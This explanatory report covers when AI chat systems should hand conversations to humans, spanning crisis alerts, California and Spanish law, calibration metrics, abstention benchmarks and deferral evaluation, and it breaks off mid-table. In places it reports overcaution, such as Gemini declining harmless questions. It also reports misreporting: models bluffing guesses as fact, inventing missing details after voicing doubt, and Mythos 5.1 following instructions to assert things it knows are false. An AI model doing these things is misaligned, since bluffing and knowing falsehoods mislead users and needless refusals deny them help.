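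Any adult with a personal ChatGPT account can name one contact, who has to accept within a week. If automated monitoring then picks up signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of trained reviewers reads the exchange, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no details from the chat.

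ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature involves other people but doesn't hand the conversation over to them. Reviewers read what the user wrote but don't reply, and the contact may be asleep or at work. *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, warns that it is not an emergency service. The possible responses to a crisis differ mainly in how much they leave to the user.

| Response | What the user still has to do | Who talks to the user |
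|---|---|---|
| Referral to a hotline | Call or text the number | A counsellor, if the user makes contact |
| Button that connects to a hotline | Press it | A counsellor, on a separate line |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Reply if the contact gets in touch | A friend or relative, possibly hours later |
| Live transfer | Stay in the conversation | A person who takes over the chat |

Only the last is a handover in the sense used in the earlier sections, and it needs trained staff on duty at all hours. Vedadi and colleagues mention one example, the mental-health chatbot Therabot, which can pass a conversation to clinicians within minutes.

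An optional alert also does nothing for people who haven't set it up. NPR's reporter had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. Trusted Contact didn't work in voice conversations at the time. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

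### Missed signals and false alarms

The published tests mostly measure whether a chatbot responds properly to a worrying message. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) reports that one consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts, and that none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. With only 14 cases, the true rate at which the first chatbot shows its banner could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%, but even at 58% it would miss about two cases in five.

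A study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND examined both kinds of error in models from 2024. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to three chatbots 100 times. They counted a reply as direct if it answered the question, and as indirect if it declined or referred the user to a hotline. According to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*, none of the chatbots directly answered questions at the highest level of risk. At the next level down, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

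Gemini's lower figure came partly from general caution. HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025) reports that Gemini was also less likely to answer harmless questions, such as requests for national statistics. ChatGPT often wouldn't name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. These results are useful signs of misses and false alarms, but they don't measure how accurately the chatbots detect people in danger, because each question was asked on its own and might have come from a researcher, a worried friend or a person at risk.

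OpenAI's two pages on Trusted Contact don't give error rates, but the sample alert includes a warning that the company's systems may misread a conversation. An invented example shows why human review is useful. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations in a week involve a serious danger. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Without review, 11 out of 12 alerts sent to friends and relatives would be false. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flagged conversation, they would have about 1,800 hours of reading that week. Review can't help with the 100 dangerous conversations that the detector missed, because the reviewers never see them.

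### California's law on companion chatbots

California made crisis referrals compulsory for some chatbots in October 2025. The law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the shop.

An operator may run a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol, and from 1 July 2027 it must report each year how many referrals it issued. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

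A second law, SB 1119, adds duties towards children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which later supported the bill, according to L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). SB 1119 keeps the general referral rule and replaces SB 243's other provisions for users known to be minors.

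Under the final text of SB 1119, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent service. The duty to notify a parent doesn't apply if the notice itself would risk serious harm to the child. An operator that notifies a parent must also tell the child it is doing so. The office of Senator Padilla, the author of both laws, describes SB 1119 as requiring notice to a parent when there is such a threat, which is stricter than the final text.

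California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties starting on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Neither law requires a live transfer. An operator can comply with both by making it easier for the user to reach someone else.

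### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, has a much simpler trigger, requiring a handover when the customer asks for a person. It covers basic services such as water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance, although sector-specific rules take precedence in the last two. It also covers other businesses that sell to consumers in Spain, such as the shop in the example, if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million.

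Article 8, in the official text from BOE (2025), Spain's state gazette, sets out the main duties:

- A company may not use answering machines or similar systems as its only form of customer service.
- A customer who is dealing with a bot must be able to request a person at any point in the interaction.
- The person must answer in real time, and on average 95% of requests must get through in under three minutes.
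- A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor. If the transfer would take more than three minutes, the company may call back on the same working day.
- The company may not end a call because the wait has become too long.

Some coverage overstates the law's limits on bots. The headline of Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026) refers to a ban on answering machines and AI, but companies may keep using bots as long as customers can bypass them. Reports of the deadline also differ. The law's preamble mentions six months to adapt, while Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) reports twelve, as does Salvador's *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (2026), which gives an end date of 28 December 2026.

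The industry association DigitalES objects that the three-minute rule resembles the standard for the emergency number 112 and would force thousands of companies to oversize their call centres. In the shop's busy hour, ten operators handle 190 three-minute calls, and by the standard queueing formula only half of the callers get through within three minutes. With 11 operators the share is 88%, and with 12 it is 97%, so the shop needs two more people in that hour. If all 12 stay on in a quiet hour with 100 calls, an average of seven will be idle. The extra staff are affordable if the shop can predict its busy hours, but much harder to afford if a storm or a broken-down delivery van makes everyone call at once. Article 8 doesn't state the period for calculating the average, which could soften the rule considerably.

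The right also overrides the queue-based rules from the previous sections. A customer who asks for a person is entitled to one even when ten cases are already waiting and the cheapest choice for the shop may be to let the system give a doubtful answer.

### Fixed rules and their costs

Fixed triggers still work when the system is confidently wrong, which is the best argument for them. g-AMIE, for example, sends a mistaken diagnosis to a physician however high its confidence. Fixed triggers are also easier to check. An inspector can tell from a call log whether a customer who asked for a person got one within three minutes, but checking a confidence threshold requires knowing how accurate the confidence estimates are. Spain's law makes checking easier still by putting the burden of proof on the company.

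These advantages are greatest when the trigger is plain from the conversation, as when a user asks for a person. California's rules still depend on software to recognise that a user is expressing suicidal thoughts, and "credible and imminent" calls for a further judgement. The system no longer has to estimate whether its answer is right, but it has to make these judgements accurately, and they are harder to verify. The yearly count of referrals doesn't measure their accuracy, because an operator that showed a hotline number in every sad conversation would report a high count, and so would one with many users in real danger.

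A right to ask for a person protects only customers who know that something is wrong. In the ten invented cases from the first section, the system was 90% sure of a wrong answer about a warranty. A customer who believed that answer would have no reason to ask for a person.

Fixed crisis triggers may also discourage people from confiding. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. An automatic alert might have brought one of them to her in time. But if she had known that ChatGPT would alert someone, she might not have told it either. One case can't settle which effect is larger. OpenAI makes alerts optional and keeps the chat private, which reduces the risk that people won't confide, but nobody is alerted about users who don't sign up.

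A false alarm does more harm when the response is more intrusive, so more intrusive responses need higher thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that failing to respond to a real crisis does 1,000 units of harm, showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does 1, and alerting a relative needlessly does 100. By the same reasoning as the cost rule, the system should show the number when the risk exceeds 0.1% and alert the relative only when it exceeds 10%. Adam's Law has a similar structure, with a referral in ordinary cases and stronger action for an imminent threat. Even showing a hotline number can affect people outside the chat, because needless calls take up counsellors' time and could lengthen the wait for someone in danger.

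## Measuring whether stated confidence is accurate

To check whether its system's stated confidence is accurate, a shop needs to log each answer, its stated confidence, and whether the answer was right. Researchers usually summarise such a log with the expected calibration error, the Brier score or AUROC. The ten invented cases from the first section are enough to show how each measure works.

### Three measures on ten answers

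The expected calibration error sorts n answers into bands by confidence. If a band holds m answers with average confidence q, and a share a of them are right, then

calibration error = sum over all bands of (m/n) · |a − q|

With bands 20 points wide, the ten cases give an error of 14 points.

| Confidence band | Cases | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
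| 20% to 39% | 10 | 30% | 0 of 1 | 30 points | 3 points |
| 40% to 59% | 9 | 55% | 1 of 1 | 45 points | 4.5 points |
| 60% to 79% | 7 and 8 | 62.5% | 1 of 2 | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 80% to 100% | 1 to 6 | 90% | 5 of 6 | 6.7 points | 4 points |

The Brier score is the average of (q − z)² over all answers, without grouping them into bands. Here q is the confidence in one answer, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration reward subtracts the same squared gap in training. The ten squared gaps add up to 1.66, so the score is 0.17. Lower is better, and a system that always reports 50% scores 0.25. Case 4, the confident mistake about the warranty, contributes 0.81, almost half the total.

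AUROC, which came to 76% for these cases in the first section, has this formula:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R · E)

R and E are the numbers of right and wrong answers, W is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and T is the number of ties.

### How each measure misleads

The calibration error depends on how the answers are divided into bands. On the same ten answers, it is 5 points with a single band, 14 with bands of 20 points, 21 with bands of 10 points, and 31 if every answer has its own band. Splitting a band never lowers the error, because it stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Chance also adds to the error, and adds more when a band holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the gap in that band will average 11 points by chance. With 1,000 answers, it will average about 1 point.

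Overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others, which hides serious faults. Suppose the system reports 70% confidence on every question, but answers every question about opening hours correctly and only 40% of those about refunds. If the two kinds are equally common, its calibration error is zero, even though its confidence on refunds is 30 percentage points too high. Its Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.12 if it reported 100% on opening hours and 40% on refunds.

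But the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and it can be better for the less useful system. The first section compared two systems that were both right 70 times in 100.

| System | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 70% | 0 points | 0.21 | 50% |
| Reports 99% when right, 90% when wrong | 26 points | 0.24 | 100% |

The constant system scores better on the first two measures, but the shop can use only the other system's confidence to decide which conversations to hand over. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it ignores whether the stated confidence is accurate. A system that reports 90% for every wrong answer still gets a perfect score if it reports a higher figure for every right one. AUROC is also unstable when errors are rare. If the warranty answer in case 4 had been right, AUROC on the ten cases would have risen from 76%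 to 94%.

All three measures also change with the questions, even if the model stays the same. The next table shows a perfectly calibrated system that is 95% sure of every easy answer and 40% sure of every hard one.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 95% | 0 points | 0.05 | 50% |
| 100 hard | 40% | 0 points | 0.24 | 50% |
| Both together | 67.5% | 0 points | 0.14 | 81% |

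The system looks worse on the Brier score when the questions get harder. It seems to discriminate well between right and wrong answers only because the last test mixes easy questions with hard ones, so a shop whose customers ask only hard questions would get none of that discrimination.

Real models seldom lower their confidence enough on hard questions, so their calibration error depends on how hard the test is. A model that always reports 95% confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated on a test where it gets 96% right. Wang and Zhang measured a 1-point error for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, but the model's accuracy there was 96%, which is one reason to treat the result with caution. A calibration error is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy, the question set and the confidence bands used.

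### Long answers and hedges

The formulas need one confidence figure per answer and one verdict on whether it is correct, and a chat reply often provides neither. Suppose the shop's system writes, "You can cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse. We refund the delivery fee, and the money arrives within five days. I think your discount code will work again." Of the four claims in this reply, only the one about five days is wrong. People rate the confidence expressed by "I think" at 63%, and an unhedged claim counts here as 100%.

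| Way of scoring | Confidence | Verdict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply, wrong if any claim is wrong | 63% | wrong | 0.40 |
| Whole reply, right if most claims are right | 63% | right | 0.14 |
| Claim by claim, averaged | 100%, 100%, 100%, 63% | right, right, wrong, right | 0.28 |

The first two methods apply the hedge to the whole reply, although the system hedged only about the discount code. They therefore treat the system as partly unsure about a mistake that it stated without a hedge. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but rewards padding. If the system added four obvious truths, such as "You have an order with us", the average would fall to 0.14, although the reply would be no more helpful.

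A single confidence figure for a long reply is also hard to interpret. If a reply contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A customer who reads "95% sure" at the end can't tell whether it applies to each claim or to the whole reply.

Scoring also requires converting each hedge into a number. Wang and Zhang describe three sources for these numbers: values that people have assigned to phrases, values learned from a small set of questions with known answers, and a language model that judges the hedge in context. The first two give a phrase the same value wherever it occurs, and learned values transfer poorly to new kinds of questions. A model judge can identify which claim a hedge applies to, but it makes mistakes.

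Those mistakes affect comparisons between systems. The judge in *AbstentionBench* only had to decide whether a reply was an abstention, and Kirichenko and colleagues found it correct on 88% of replies that people had labelled. If such a judge errs equally often in both directions, a model that never abstains will appear to abstain 12% of the time, and one that always abstains will appear to abstain 88% of the time. Measured differences between models then shrink by about a quarter. Changing the judge can also move scores by itself. Scores rose slightly when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of its tests.

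### Why tests reward guessing

Most well-known tests don't measure confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep presenting guesses as facts. They define a hallucination as a plausible false statement. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

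Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues first prove that a calibrated base model will make errors on such facts after pretraining, even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The second half concerns why later training doesn't remove these errors. Like the usual training reward, a right-or-wrong test gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model that admits doubt will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer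 that contains made-up content.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. As in the penalty experiments, a penalty of λ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of λ/(1 + λ). With λ = t/(1 − t), that threshold is

[t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

The penalty, t/(1 − t), is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 2 for a target of 67%.) The shop's costs led to a threshold of 75%, so a test that matched them would deduct 3 points per error.

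Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 correctly and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. One version of the model answers everything and gets 65 right and 35 wrong. A second version abstains on the 40 doubtful questions and gets 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Penalty per error | Always answers | Abstains when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 57 |
| 1 | 30 | 54 |
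| 3 | −40 | 48 |
| 9 | −250 | 30 |

Only the ordinary scoring in the first row favours the version that bluffs.

Some school and university entrance exams have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues want two changes to how AI tests apply such penalties. First, the instructions should state the confidence target, so that a model can adapt to it. An auditor could then vary the target and check whether the model makes fewer errors when it is higher. Second, the main tests that developers already compete on should include the penalties. They think a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing.

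### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that web search does not eliminate hallucinations, because a search sometimes fails to find an answer, and a right-or-wrong test then still rewards guessing. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. They also dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be far less useful than a language model.

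The choice of confidence target could be criticized as arbitrary, since the harm of an error differs between a pub quiz and a hospital. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but think stating the target matters more than choosing the ideal one. A single model could adjust to a stated penalty and do best at every penalty level, whereas under a hidden penalty, a cautious model and a bold one would each suit some applications.

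They concede more about how crude the categories are. Right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedges and clarifying questions, and don't separate minor mistakes from dangerous falsehoods. This is a serious gap for a dialogue system, because under the proposed scoring, asking which order to cancel scores zero, the same as "I can't tell", although the question may help solve the customer's problem one turn later.

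In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, stating a penalty did little to make models abstain, but training them with the same scoring did. Penalties in test instructions would therefore reveal the problem at first, and fixing it would depend on developers changing their training to do well on the new tests. The proposal's account of incentives is hard to dispute, but the mathematics can't show how strongly leaderboards influence developers.

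At least one prominent ranking now gives models credit for abstaining instead of answering wrongly. According to the writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. Even that 5% can make abstaining score higher than guessing. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, earns 6 points for accuracy. It earns another 3.75 for avoiding hallucinations, because it gave wrong answers to only a quarter of the questions it didn't get right, which brings its total to 9.75. If it guessed on the other 30 and got six right, it would earn 6.6 for accuracy and nothing for avoiding hallucinations.

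### Refusing too little and too much

A model cannot answer some questions, however much it knows. In one example from *AbstentionBench*, a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues built the benchmark from 20 question sets that together contain more than 35,000 such questions. These involve missing details, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion and things nobody knows. They made three of the sets by deleting the context before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

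Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some recognised nearly all the questions with unknown answers, but abstention was close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Larger versions of Llama abstained hardly more often than smaller ones.

Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing a missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. A prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped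 the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, without causing many needless refusals.

A test of abstention also has to count those needless refusals, because a model that declines every question will abstain on all the unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore report both precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Precision was generally high, but it depends on the mix of questions. If a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, 89% of its abstentions are warranted on a test with equal numbers of each. If only one in 20 of the shop's customers asks something unanswerable, the share drops to 30%, so most customers who read "I can't tell" asked a question that could be answered.

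More recent models show how closely the two errors are linked. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of stated preferences and asked whether one item ranked above another. Sometimes the answer followed from a chain of comparisons, and sometimes nothing linked the two items. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose it when the answer did follow. Without that option, GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B did well on the unanswerable questions because they stopped searching too early and concluded that no chain existed, so they failed on questions where one did. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would have made this look like good judgment. The shop's system could make the same error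 by overlooking a clause in the terms and telling the customer that the terms don't cover the case.

### Scores of current models

The most widely reported test with a penalty for errors is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. With c right answers, i wrong ones, h partly right ones and a abstentions,

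net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + h + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (h + i + a)

The net score deducts 1 point per error, which corresponds to a target of 50%. Only a reply that gives no answer counts as an abstention, so a hedged guess is treated the same as an unhedged one.

At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but on the questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time and Grok 4 did so 64% of the time, instead of declining to answer.

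Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard for the previous version, *AA-Omniscience*, with 44. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Net scores on the public and private questions are almost the same, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public set.

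Readers can also use the published figures to estimate roughly how many answers two of the leading models got right and wrong, and what those models would score under other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
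| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Gemini is much better at declining questions it would get wrong. At the shop's penalty of 3, Fable would score barely more than a program that never answers. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty, and a shop's system can look up the shop's terms instead of relying on memory. These figures therefore indicate how the models tend to behave, but they don't predict the models' errors in customer service.

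The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the previous leaderboard, 1%, but it is too small to answer many of the questions correctly and must have declined nearly all the rest.

Developers report similar scores in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9% and got 27% wrong, for a net score of 33. Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though it would look like an improvement if measured by accuracy alone.

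The same card describes a weakness that factual tests don't capture. When it judges the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. If a shop instructs its system to reassure customers about delivery dates, the system could therefore give confident answers that the model doesn't believe.

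## Measuring whether handovers come at the right time

Unlike a test of factual knowledge, a log of customer conversations has no answer key for when the system should have handed over to an employee. The log shows what happened after the system kept a case or handed it over, but not what would have happened with the other choice.

### The missing outcome

Suppose the shop's system keeps 600 of 1,000 conversations and hands over 400. The table shows the share of problems that each side solves, including the figures that the shop can't see.

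| | Conversations | System solves | Staff solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the system | 600 | 90% | 95% (unseen) |
| Handed over | 400 | 40% (unseen) | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 70% (unseen) | 85% (unseen) |

Staff are better than the system at both kinds of case, and a handover raises the chance of a solution by 30 percentage points. Yet the visible figures show the system solving 90% of its cases and staff solving 70% of theirs. Handovers seem to do harm only because staff get the harder cases.

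Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect, like working out whether a drug helped the patients who took it. The easiest remedy is to have the system draft an answer to each case it hands over, which the shop marks later without showing it to the customer. These shadow answers would reveal the missing 40%, and so the 30-point benefit.

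Overall accuracy understates the benefit of each handover. Together, the system and staff solve 82% of the 1,000 problems, only 12 percentage points more than the system would solve alone. Palomba and colleagues prove that this gain always equals the benefit per handover times the share of cases handed over, here 30 points times 40%. On posts labelled for hate speech, people were right about 30 points more often than the model on the 10% of posts it deferred, so deferral raised overall accuracy by only about 3 points. An average can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy by up to 26 points for male patients, but the researchers found no clear gain for female patients.

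Shadow answers are less informative in a conversation. The shop can grade a draft reply about the delivery fee, but it can't see what the customer would have written next or whether the system would have corrected a mistake two turns later.

Without shadow answers, the shop can compare cases on either side of its threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 75%, conversations at 74% and 76% should be nearly alike, so any jump in the share solved is probably due to the handover. At the shop's costs, a handover is worth its cost when staff are at least 25 points more likely to be right. A bigger jump means the threshold is too low, and a smaller one means it is too high. The method needs many cases near the threshold and gives no information about those far from it. On Palomba and colleagues' real data, many estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

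As in Kiyani and colleagues' method, the shop can learn about the cases the system keeps by handing over a few at random and weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose the system hands over a random 60 of its 600 kept cases, and in three of them an employee solves a problem that the system's draft got wrong. Each of the three counts as ten, so the estimate is 30 missed handovers. If the 400 ordinary handovers made the difference in 120 cases, the system missed an estimated 30 of the 150 cases where a person would have helped, or a fifth. With only three such cases in the sample, the true number of missed handovers could be anywhere from about 6 to 84.

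The shop could also have the system keep a random sample of the cases it would normally hand over. This would show how whole conversations unfold without human help, but it would leave some customers with a system that will probably fail them. The shop must exclude crisis messages and cases where customers have a legal right to speak to a person.

A shop can use matched comparisons without running an experiment on handovers. It pairs each conversation that was handed over with a similar one that wasn't. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, pairing chats at Alibaba on twelve recorded characteristics. Matching can't correct for anything missing from the log, such as a customer's mood on arrival.

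### Risk-coverage curves

A single score can mislead even when every outcome is known. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives right answers to only about 5%, against 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

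A fair comparison therefore holds coverage fixed and compares risk, the share of the system's answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage, and a lower curve is better. In the ten invented cases from the first section, the risk is zero up to 30% coverage, rises to 25% when the system also answers the warranty question, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and reaches 30% when the system answers everything.

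Zhang and colleagues split the risk r at coverage c into parts:

r = r₀/c − a − d(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and d is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. The term a is the net number of wrong answers that extra training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. In the ten cases at 70% coverage, r₀ is 30%, a is zero, and two of the three withheld answers were wrong, so r = 0.43 − 0.29 = 0.14, or 14%.

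They used this formula to examine a model trained to abstain. Its d averaged 84.3% over nine combinations of model and question set. The untrained model reached 59.5% with a threshold on its token probabilities, but 84.6% with semantic entropy. The trained model still had a lower risk, because training had also improved its answers. A shop that can run repeated samples may therefore lose little by keeping the decision outside the model, where it can change the threshold at any time.

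### Scoring the system and the person together

A risk-coverage curve doesn't measure what happens to the customer after the handover. The next table adds the mistakes staff would be expected to make on the ten cases, assuming they are right 90% of the time. It also adds the shop's costs, which are 5 per handover and 20 per wrong answer.

| System answers | System's errors | Risk | Staff's expected errors | Joint errors | Total cost |
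|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cases | 0 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 49 |
| 6 cases | 1 | 17% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 48 |
| 7 cases | 1 | 14% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 41 |
| 9 cases | 2 | 22% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 47 |
| 10 cases | 3 | 30% | 0 | 3.0 | 60 |

The risk is zero when the system answers three cases, but staff still give customers 0.7 wrong answers on average. The total cost is lowest when the system answers seven. If each handover also makes customers wait, at a cost of 5, the total is lowest when the system answers nine, at 52 compared with 56 for seven.

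The staff's 90% accuracy is an average over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the accuracy of the shop's staff fell by the same 11 points, the shop's best threshold would drop from 65% to 54%. Even in a simple picture-labelling task, nine annotators who had passed the attention checks lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

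Missing outcomes are a problem here too, because the system can check a person's accuracy only on the cases it hands over. Mou and colleagues' method bases each decision partly on whether the person got the last handed-over case right, and keeps using that result until a new one arrives. A person whose accuracy recovers after lunch might therefore get no cases that would show the recovery. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds that each handover changes the person's later accuracy, which first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. A test that replays old logs with a fixed staff accuracy will miss this effect and overstate the performance of any policy that sends staff far more cases than they used to handle.

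### A score that allows for near misses

A handover can also be the right decision a little too early or too late. Liu and colleagues, who built the 2020 handover detector for Taobao chats, devised the Golden Transfer within Tolerance score, or GT-T, to give partial credit in such cases. For each message that a detector flags, the score measures the distance Δ, in messages, to a point where a handover was due, and awards

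exp[−Δ² / (2T²(1 − λs))]

T is the tolerance in messages, and s is 1 for a late flag and −1 for an early one. The parameter λ, between −1 and 1, sets which error matters more. Each flag gets the highest credit that any due point gives it, and the chat's score is the average over all flags. If a chat has no due point, the score is 1 when the detector flags nothing and 0 otherwise. If a chat has a due point and the detector flags nothing, the score is 0.

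In Liu and colleagues' example, a handover is due at the sixth message and the detector flags the fifth. With λ = 0, the score is exp(−1/(2T²)), which is 0.61 for a tolerance T of one message, 0.88 for two and 0.95 for three. The standard F1 score would be zero, no better than if the detector had flagged a message at random.

With a tolerance of one message, λ has this effect:

| λ | One message early | One message late |
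|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

A shop with idle staff and impatient customers would choose a positive λ, and one with a long queue would choose a negative λ. The choice can change which detector looks best. In the chats about make-up, two of the rival models swapped ranks as λ rose from −0.5 to −0.25. Liu and colleagues still report their main results with λ at zero, as does the 2021 follow-up, so in those results leaving a customer waiting and calling an employee too soon count as equally bad.

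A more serious weakness is that the score averages only over the messages that the detector flagged, so due points it missed may not lower the score. For example, in the chat about the "buy two, get one free" offer, experts marked handovers as due at messages 7, 9 and 12. The table compares the two real detectors with an invented one that flags only message 12, where the customer asks whether any human is there.

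| Detector | Messages flagged | GT-T, tolerance 1 | F1 |
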